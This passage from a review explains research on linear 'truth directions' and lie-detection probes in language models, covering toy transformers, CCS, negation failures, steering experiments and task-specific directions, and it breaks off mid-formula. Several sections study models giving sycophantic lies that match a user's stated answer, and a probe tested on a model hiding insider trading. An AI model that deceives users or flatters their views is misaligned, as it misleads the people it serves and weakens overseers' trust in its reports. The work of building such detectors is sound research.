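In a second set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights, including the attention weights and the vector for each token. Their main network had one layer, 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with $\rho$ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. At that point it gave the correct attribute a probability of almost 1 even in false sequences, and a linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones.

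The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, of which only about 10,000 were false. Around the same time, the probability the network gave to the correct attribute in false sequences began to fall. It makes sense that the signal appeared only after the network had learned to recall attributes, because the circuit compares the stated attribute with a recalled one. As in the simpler network, true and false sequences separated only after normalisation.

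When every training sequence is true ($\rho$ = 1), inferring truth brings no benefit, since $H_2(1)$ is 0. The simple network with fixed attention still learned to separate true sequences from false ones, though its training included no false ones. This is probably because the cancellation has another use. After "France Paris Japan", the recalled attribute Paris would compete with Tokyo if the token "Paris" did not cancel it. If this explanation is right, training rewarded removing a fact already used, and the ability to detect falsehoods is a by-product, much as Sober's toy selects green balls because they are small.

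When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights at $\rho$ = 1, no truth signal appeared. Their analysis of the gradients suggests that this is because training moves the attention at "Japan" onto "Japan" itself, so the first pair no longer interferes and there is nothing to cancel. With one false sequence in a thousand, the signal did appear, although later than at lower values of $\rho$. These networks differ only in their training data, so the comparison is good evidence about selected-effect function. In the fully trained network, the signal exists because it helps to predict what follows a false statement. The simple network can't support that conclusion, because it develops the signal with or without false sequences in its training data.

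### Larger networks and natural text

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false, and trained transformers that had two, five or nine layers and included feed-forward steps. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. But each network learned only one relation at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single signal would cover languages, birthplaces and employers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out the same gap.

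Evidence from a model trained on ordinary web text is more mixed. Ravfogel and colleagues tested copies of Pythia-6.9B that EleutherAI had released from many stages of training. They gave each copy factual statements to complete, each after a context that was either entirely true or entirely false. They measured how often the model completed the statement correctly and how well a probe could classify the context as true or false.

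| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grew during memorisation rather than after it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happened because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. A large model may therefore have a truth signal for the same reason as the small network but compute it differently. They present their circuit as one possible mechanism and expect there are others.

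They also tested whether a finished model behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, completed sentences about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. We would expect this drop if the model had learned that falsehoods cluster, but a model could also show it by treating the two sentences as examples to imitate, even if falsehoods had not clustered in its training text.

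The steering test bears more directly on the truth signal. A probe on Llama-3-8B's activations classified the CounterFact sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues steered the model along the difference-of-means direction at layer 11, with a strength of 3. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Steering along this direction can therefore influence the answer, and it seems to offset at least part of the effect of a misleading context. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would make the case stronger.

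Context may also change the direction itself. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations just before a true answer and just before a false one. They compared this difference with and without a supporting passage, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and much closer in the middle ones, but they never fully aligned. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had stored. A direction computed from isolated statements may therefore fit less well in a misleading context, where an accurate signal would be most useful.

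### The usual attribute and the true one

In the artificial data, the "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. If most sequences paired Australia with Sydney, the network would memorise Sydney, and "Australia Canberra" would leave the longer vector that marks a false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly equate truth with frequency, so their experiments can't distinguish a signal for truth from a signal for what people often write.

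After a false statement, the fully trained network lowers the probability of an attribute that it has memorised correctly. This reduces its penalty, because the next attribute in such a sequence is random. The signal is performing its selected-effect function, and accuracy falls as a result. So even where the usual attribute is the true one, the signal doesn't exist to make answers accurate. If an assistant inherited such a mechanism from pre-training, a user who opened with two misconceptions would be less likely to get a correct answer to the next question, even though nothing in the model had malfunctioned.

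The artificial data also make false attributes random, whereas real falsehoods often follow a pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this matters by training transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. A model that only matched the training frequencies would give it 50%. With random errors, the largest of his main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49%.

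The preference for correct solutions was modest, and on his main data it was absent in smaller models. The correct solution did keep a small advantage when a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem, but the overall pattern suggests that next-token prediction disfavours errors because they are unpredictable, and does little or nothing to disfavour a false system that is consistent and as common as the true one. In a version of Ravfogel and colleagues' data where each subject had one fixed false attribute, a network could learn to infer which set of attributes a sequence was using. If both sets were equally common, nothing in the data would identify either as the true one.

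### The persona hypothesis

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed that models learn about truth from the way text clusters. On this account, training text comes from many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site. Agents that tend to be truthful also share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and together they form a truthful persona. A model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text as that persona would.

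Ravfogel and colleagues regard their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify this idea. The two accounts differ in the cue a model uses to detect untruthful text. For Joshi and colleagues it can be the style, while the small network has to compare a statement with a memorised fact. A large model could easily do both, but one that relies on style should classify a falsehood in encyclopedic prose as truthful, whereas one that relies on memory should classify it as false.

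Some of Joshi and colleagues' evidence fits their own account better. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that invites common misconceptions. A probe on the activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. The small network's circuit could not do this, because it can check only completed statements. But some of the questions contain false assumptions, which a model could check.

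They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement. However, the model may have learned to say "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, human raters judged 54% of answers truthful before truthful fine-tuning and 59% after it, a difference within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share from 54% to 31%, so the effect of training on false answers carried over to the new questions more clearly than the effect of training on truthful ones.

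Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations by invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, combining 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one data set, some agents were mostly truthful on every operator. In the other, each fully observed agent was truthful on only two of the four operators, with little overlap between agents. The researchers then tested the network's predictions for a new agent on one operator, after that agent had been truthful on the other three. The network mostly predicted true answers if its training data had contained a group of consistently truthful agents, and mostly false ones if it had not.

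The task is easier than it would be in real text, because each equation starts with a token that names the agent. The true and false answers are also about equally hard to compute, and Joshi and colleagues leave open whether that holds outside arithmetic. They also can't say whether the features that define a persona in a large model are closely related to truth or only correlate with it.

Their last experiment examined how the network arrives at a false answer. For an agent who was usually wrong, probes on the last layer decoded the true answer for 93% of equations on the fourth operator and the false answer for 96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 48% and 25%. The network apparently computes both answers and then selects the one that suits the agent. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make large models more truthful in a similar way, by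 changing which answer the model selects without having to teach it a new one.

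## Truth directions found with true and false statements

Unlike Ravfogel and colleagues, who could retrain their small networks, most researchers start with a model that is already trained. They give it a list of true and false statements and look for a direction in its activations that separates the true ones from the false ones. Much of the later work responds to a method from 2022. Critics soon showed that this kind of search can easily find a direction that tracks something other than truth.

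### A search without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn to copy human mistakes, and questions that nobody can answer have no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). Instead of labels, CCS relies on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

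They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. A linear probe then gives the "yes" text a probability $p^+$ of being true and the "no" text a probability $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all the pairs, of

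$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

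CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten data sets and five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed at about 83%. The misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS is more robust to them comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

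Many properties besides truth can satisfy the loss, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves. Suppose a probe outputs $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ for questions that have some arbitrary property, such as an even number of letters, and the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them.

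So Farquhar and colleagues tested what training does find. They took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt contained the opinion of someone called Alice, again assigned at random, and the probe followed Alice. (The prompt did introduce her as an expert whom everyone copies, so a reader might have followed her too.)

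Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction along which data vary most, gave similar results without using the logic of "yes" and "no". CCS seems to find whatever is most prominent once the subtraction step has removed the final word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. On ordinary questions, that feature often is knowledge, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues.

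### Probes that fail on the word "not"

Labels specify what a probe should find, but they don't guarantee that the probe finds it. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, failed on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, trained them on other subjects, and tested them on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy was between 37% and 41%.

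A score that far below 50% is informative, because a probe that had found nothing would be right about half the time. The probe had found something that stayed high when "not" was inserted. This could be the association between words, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without a negation, or it could be the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about where cities are and −0.63 for their negations. For statements translating Spanish words, it was 0.95, and −0.89 for their negations.

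Levinstein and Herrmann then added the positive versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had not found a representation of truth. However, the negations made up about 3% of the training statements, so a probe that ignored the word "not" would still have classified nearly all the training statements correctly.

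### Marks and Tegmark's design

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements simple enough that a wrong classification would reflect the probe or the representation, not the model's ignorance. Each of their curated data sets has one subject and one template. Some contain statements about cities, translations of Spanish words, or comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Others contain negations of the city and translation statements, comparisons with "smaller", or pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they drew each wrong country in proportion to how often it appears in the true ones, so that a probe could not do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. They also tested on messier collections of claims from earlier studies.

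Their patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto located three groups of activations that affect the model's answer. The first is at the name of the city and probably represents the city. The last is at the end of the prompt and already encodes the answer, since applying the model's output step directly to it produces words like "true". The middle group is at the end of the statement, including its full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this group represents whether the statement is true and trained their probes there.

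Marks and Tegmark compared CCS with two kinds of probe trained on labels. Logistic regression finds the weights that best fit the labels. The mass-mean probe is the difference-of-means probe described earlier. It converts an activation $x$ into the probability $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top}x)$, where $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ is the difference of means and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the test statements were of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark used $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$ instead. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label, and multiplying by its inverse reduces interference from features other than truth.

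To test whether the model uses a direction, they gave it two Spanish translations labelled true or false, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe's direction to the middle group of activations if the third statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. They scaled each vector so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. None of the probes had been trained on translations.

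The outcome is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Call this $PD^+$ for true statements and $PD^-$ for false ones, and mark the values after the intervention with a star. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes:

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-}\qquad \text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}}=\frac{PD^+_*-PD^+}{PD^--PD^+}$$

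Suppose the model averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and the intervention raises the average for false ones to 0.5. The intervention closes 1.1 of the 1.4 gap, so its effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
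|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
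| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

On LLaMA-2-13B, the two probes trained on cities classified the translations about equally well, but steering with the mass-mean direction had several times the effect of steering with the other probe's direction. A made-up example in which each activation is two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose true and false statements about a city have the activations (6, 1) and (2, 1), and true and false statements about an animal have (−2, −1) and (−6, −1). Being true adds 4 to the first number, while the subject changes both.

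The difference of means is (4, 0), which is exactly what truth adds. It is a poor classifier, because a threshold of 0 misclassifies the false statement about a city and the true one about an animal. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −4), which scores both true statements at 2 and both false ones at −2. The second number depends on the subject, and weighting it by −4 cancels the subject's effect on the first.

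Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule makes the logistic-regression steering vector about (0.24, −0.94). Suppose the model's later layers use the first number for truth and get the subject from somewhere else. The mass-mean vector then changes the first number by 4, and the logistic-regression vector changes it by 0.24, about a seventeenth as much. If the later layers instead combined the two numbers just as the classifier does, both vectors would work equally well. Classification accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because it depends only on what the activations contain.

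In the 70B model, the difference between the two city probes nearly disappears, so the advantage of mass-mean directions doesn't hold in general. Training data that make a probe more accurate also don't always make its direction better for steering. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the mass-mean steering effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

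### Truth or likely text?

As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text without factual claims. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to separate the two kinds of ending classified translations well, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they differ. Since probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did well on a much wider range of datasets, the models must encode something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

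The steering results are harder to interpret. The mass-mean direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13B model. In the false-to-true test, its effect was about nine tenths that of the direction trained on true and false statements about cities.

Some of these effects could come from merely disrupting the model. If an intervention leaves the model with the same average answer for true and false statements, the two effects add up to 1, whatever that average is. For example, moving the earlier averages of 0.8 and −0.6 to 0 gives effects of 0.57 and 0.43. Only a sum above 1 shows that the model has begun to reverse its answers. For the mass-mean direction trained on cities, the sum is 1.67 on the 13B model and 1.47 on the 70B model. For the control direction, trained on likely text, it is 1.24 and 0.95. The truth directions therefore reverse the model's answers more than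 the control does, and on the 70B model disruption alone could explain the control's effects.

But 1.24 is still more than disruption alone explains. The 13B model may use the likelihood of a translation as a cue to whether it is correct, which would be sensible where the two have a correlation of 0.95. Or the direction for likely text may partly overlap with a separate truth direction. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help distinguish these explanations. For example, "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" is false but made of words that go together. If the model judges negations by reversing a likelihood signal, raising that signal should move it towards "FALSE", whereas raising a truth signal should move it towards "TRUE".

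Even that experiment would not rule out other explanations. As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, their statements are all uncontroversial, so they can't be used to tell whether a direction represents what is true or what most people believe.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the negation failures that doesn't require giving up on a truth direction. They model the average activation of a statement as

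$$\hat a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the data set, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

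A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart, and a difference of means on such data gives $2(t_G+t_P)$. For negated statements the difference between true and false is $2(t_G-t_P)$. Along the direction $t_G+t_P$, true negated statements therefore score higher than false ones by

$$2(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=2\left(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If the two vectors have the same length, the probe can't separate the average true statement from the average false one. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe scores the average false statement higher, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels out $t_P$, which is probably why adding negations helped Marks and Tegmark's probes.

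In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On subjects left out of training, $t_P$ had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma and Mistral models. $t_G$ also worked on German translations of the statements.

The direction $t_P$ may represent whether a claim was true before it was negated, since the product $\tau p$ is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A model could compute this by checking whether Paris and France are associated, then account for "not" in a later step. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions became perpendicular,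 and finally they aligned. We would expect this if $t_P$ dominates in early layers and $t_G$ dominates later.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared models of different strength. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so they attributed the earlier failures to the models rather than the probes. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard, but the trend still fits the formula if $t_G$ grows relative to $t_P$ in stronger models. They also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes alone weren't creating the separation.

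Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. When they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, so other signals also correlate with truth within a single subject. They didn't steer along either direction, so their results don't show whether the model uses $t_G$, $t_P$ or both.

### Sentences that come before

Most statements in these data sets appear without context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) adds relevant sentences before the statements. In one example, the added sentences are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The statement that follows is that June is the right answer to a question about when New York has its shortest days.

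Schouten and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B using claims without premises, then tested it on claims preceded by premises. The probe's average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for claims that the premises supported, and fell to 0.24 for claims that they contradicted. So the probe's score depends on what the text has already asserted, as well as on anything the model learned in training. Sensitivity to relevant premises might be desirable in a measure of belief, but unrelated premises moved the score 0.90 times as much as relevant ones on average, and strings of random characters moved it 1.04 times as much. When the probe was trained on examples with premises, these ratios fell to 0.58 and 0.52. A lie detector developed on isolated sentences could therefore classify a statement differently because of irrelevant text earlier in the conversation.

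Schouten and colleagues also steered Llama-2-13B, but they changed the activations of the premises and measured how the probe scored the claim that followed. When they pushed the premises towards "false", the probe's probability for supported claims fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for contradicted claims rose. The effect is modest, and they measured it with the probe rather than the model's answers, but it shows that changing the apparent truth of one sentence can affect that of another that follows from it. Herrmann and Levinstein require a model to use its beliefs, and this effect is closer to such use than a changed answer to "true or false?" about the same sentence is.

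### Cones of directions

By 2025 researchers had also begun to ask how many separate directions can change a model's verdict. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to change the verdict instead of deriving them by comparing averages. Adding a vector to the activation had to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, and removing the part of the activation along that vector had to make it answer "No" to true ones. The model's responses to ordinary instructions also had to stay almost unchanged. A truth cone is the set of all combinations of several such perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights that are not all zero.

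For each cone, they sampled 64 combinations of its vectors and measured how often the intervention switched the model's answer. With five vectors, the average was 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B and 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B. It was lower in smaller models, at 65.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27.1% in Gemma-2-2B, although cones of one and two dimensions had worked every time in Gemma-2-2B.

In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.23 with the difference-of-means direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The other vectors had a similarity of practically zero, and Yu and colleagues suggest that they represent other aspects of factual reasoning, such as certainty or the subject of the statement.

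I think it is at least as likely that the vectors simply push the model towards "Yes" or "No". Yu and colleagues trained them to switch these two answers, and checked for side effects on tasks such as summarising and rewriting, which rarely call for either word. A vector that reversed the answer to any yes-or-no question would have passed those checks. The interventions also worked best at the last token and between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers, where the model may already be settling on its answer. One test would be to ask the model "Is it false that Paris is in France?", to which the right answer is "No". A vector that makes the model treat a true statement as false should change this answer to "Yes", while one that only favours "No" should not change it.

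## One truth direction or many, before and after post-training

Bürger and colleagues needed two directions to cover plain and negated statements, and Yu and colleagues trained up to five that could each change a model's verdict. Both teams used short factual statements, but a lie detector would also have to work on a wrong step in a calculation, or on an answer that a model gives only because the user wants it. A probe trained on easy statements could check hard ones if one direction separates true from false in all these cases, but if each case has its own direction, developers need labelled examples of every kind of falsehood they hope to catch.

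### Directions that differ from task to task

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that each task has its own truth direction. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven data sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics. For each data set, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. The probes transferred among three data sets that test recall of general facts, but there was little transfer to or from biology and mathematics.

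Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and more similar pairs tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most of the numbers in an activation a weight of zero. Most pairs of these probes had less than 15% overlap in the numbers they used. The researchers also tried training on the six other tasks, taking the best weighted sum of the six other probes, and using a more flexible classifier made of 16 small networks. None did as well as a probe trained on the target task. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models probably have several geometries of truth that can't be reconciled.

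The failed transfers are better evidence for this than the angles are. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so probes with a similarity of 0.4 have a good deal in common. Sparse probes also exaggerate differences, because when several dimensions carry the same information, a probe may keep only one, and two probes can easily keep different ones.

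The results also depend on the labels, which for Azizian and colleagues mark whether an answer is correct. If a model firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that tracks its belief should give "Sydney" a high score, which would count as an error. To predict whether an answer is correct, a probe may have to use signs that the model is unsure, and these could differ between recalling a date and multiplying two numbers. So a model might have one signal for what it believes is true, even if predicting its mistakes on different tasks takes different probes.

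Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also report nearly perpendicular directions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the activations for right and wrong answers to school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.17, which they take to mean that the models keep different notions of correctness in independent subspaces.

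Their transfer results don't fit this interpretation very well. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, choosing answers with the science direction instead of the model's own probabilities raised accuracy on biology questions by 20 percentage points. The direction from biology questions gave no improvement, and its similarity to the science direction was below 0.16. Since Armstrong and colleagues estimated each direction from at most 50 questions, random error could also have made the directions look less alike than they are.

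### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying, Shauli Ravfogel and two colleagues, proposes that the evidence for one truth direction is compatible with the evidence for many. On this hypothesis, a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. The researchers tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five types of truth.

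| Type | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

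Each type has about 1,200 examples, except the ethical one, which has 4,000. For the first four types, the researchers presented each statement as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact". They averaged the layer 33 activations over the reply and trained logistic-regression probes on the averages. They chose this layer and kind of probe because the combination transferred best among the types, so the transfer scores may be slightly too high.

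They also built a set of *sycophantic lies* from multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They first asked the model each question without any context and treated its answer as its belief. Then they asked again, adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. Suppose the model first chose A. If the user states D and the model now answers D, the answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the question and biography are the same, but the user states A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement alone.

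In the last set, called *expectation-inverted*, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and true or false statements follow. Because the user expects falsehoods, the researchers label the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
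| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five types | Either set of lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types | About 0.28 |
| All sets jointly | Each set | Close to the best single probe |

Probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the others, and to some existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive, such as hiding insider trading. But some of the transfer among the types could come from wording. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the types and produced the false ones by negating true ones, sometimes by simply adding "not". A probe that treated "not" as a sign of falsehood would therefore have some success on all four. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a way to measure this problem by training a classifier on the words alone and testing how well it transfers.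 When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the classifier scored 0.00, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.07 for the 13B model and 0.55 for the 70B model. The meaning of a transfer score of 0.55 therefore depends on what the wording alone would score.

Because every label in the expectation-inverted set is reversed, a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, while one that tracked whether a statement was what the user asked for would score close to 1. The score of 0.55 fits neither, so the request to play a dishonest person must alter the activations enough that the probes no longer separate true statements from false ones. This agrees with *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which found that even an instruction to judge correctness can change a truth probe's direction and damage its transfer. The score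 of 0.28 for transfer in the opposite direction suggests that the probe trained on inverted labels learned partly to track literal truth with the sign reversed.

The changed answers in the sycophantic set also may not all be lies. If a physics professor says the answer to a physics question is D, that is some evidence for D, and an unsure model could come to believe it and answer D honestly. The model changed its answer on 8.5% of the questions, and less often when it had been confident. Ying's team reduced the problem by keeping only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5, and got similar results when they kept only cases where the first answer was correct. A better check would be to ask the neutral question again after the model had read the professor's opinion.

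The joint probe's success could come from a single general direction or from a sum of unrelated signals. Suppose an activation has two numbers. True and false facts have the activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers have (0, 2) and (0, −2). A probe trained only on facts finds the direction (1, 0), which scores all answers to users at 0. A probe trained on both sets finds (1, 1), which scores every true or honest case at 2 and every false or sycophantic one at −2. It classifies every case correctly even though the activations contain no signal common to both sets.

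A joint probe is less likely to be adding up separate signals for the five types, since a probe trained on one type already works on the rest. The types share either a truth signal or some feature of the data, such as wording. Probes trained on one of the two sets of lies hardly transfer to the other, so the joint probe may simply have added a separate signal for each set.

### Comparing probes by the scores they give

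Ordinary cosine similarity treats every number in an activation equally. In the study by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along directions where the activations barely vary have almost no effect on its scores, but they still affect its cosine similarity to other probes.

Suppose two true statements have the activations (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), and two false ones have (−2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1). Probe A has the weights (1, 3) and probe B has (1, −3).

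| Activation | Truth | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | True | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| (2, −0.1) | True | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| (−2, 0.1) | False | −1.7 | −2.3 |
| (−2, −0.1) | False | −2.3 | −1.7 |

The cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, as if the probes were near opposites. Yet both separate the statements perfectly, and they give them similar scores. Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting the comparison with $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data:

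$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

In the example, the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The similarity is therefore

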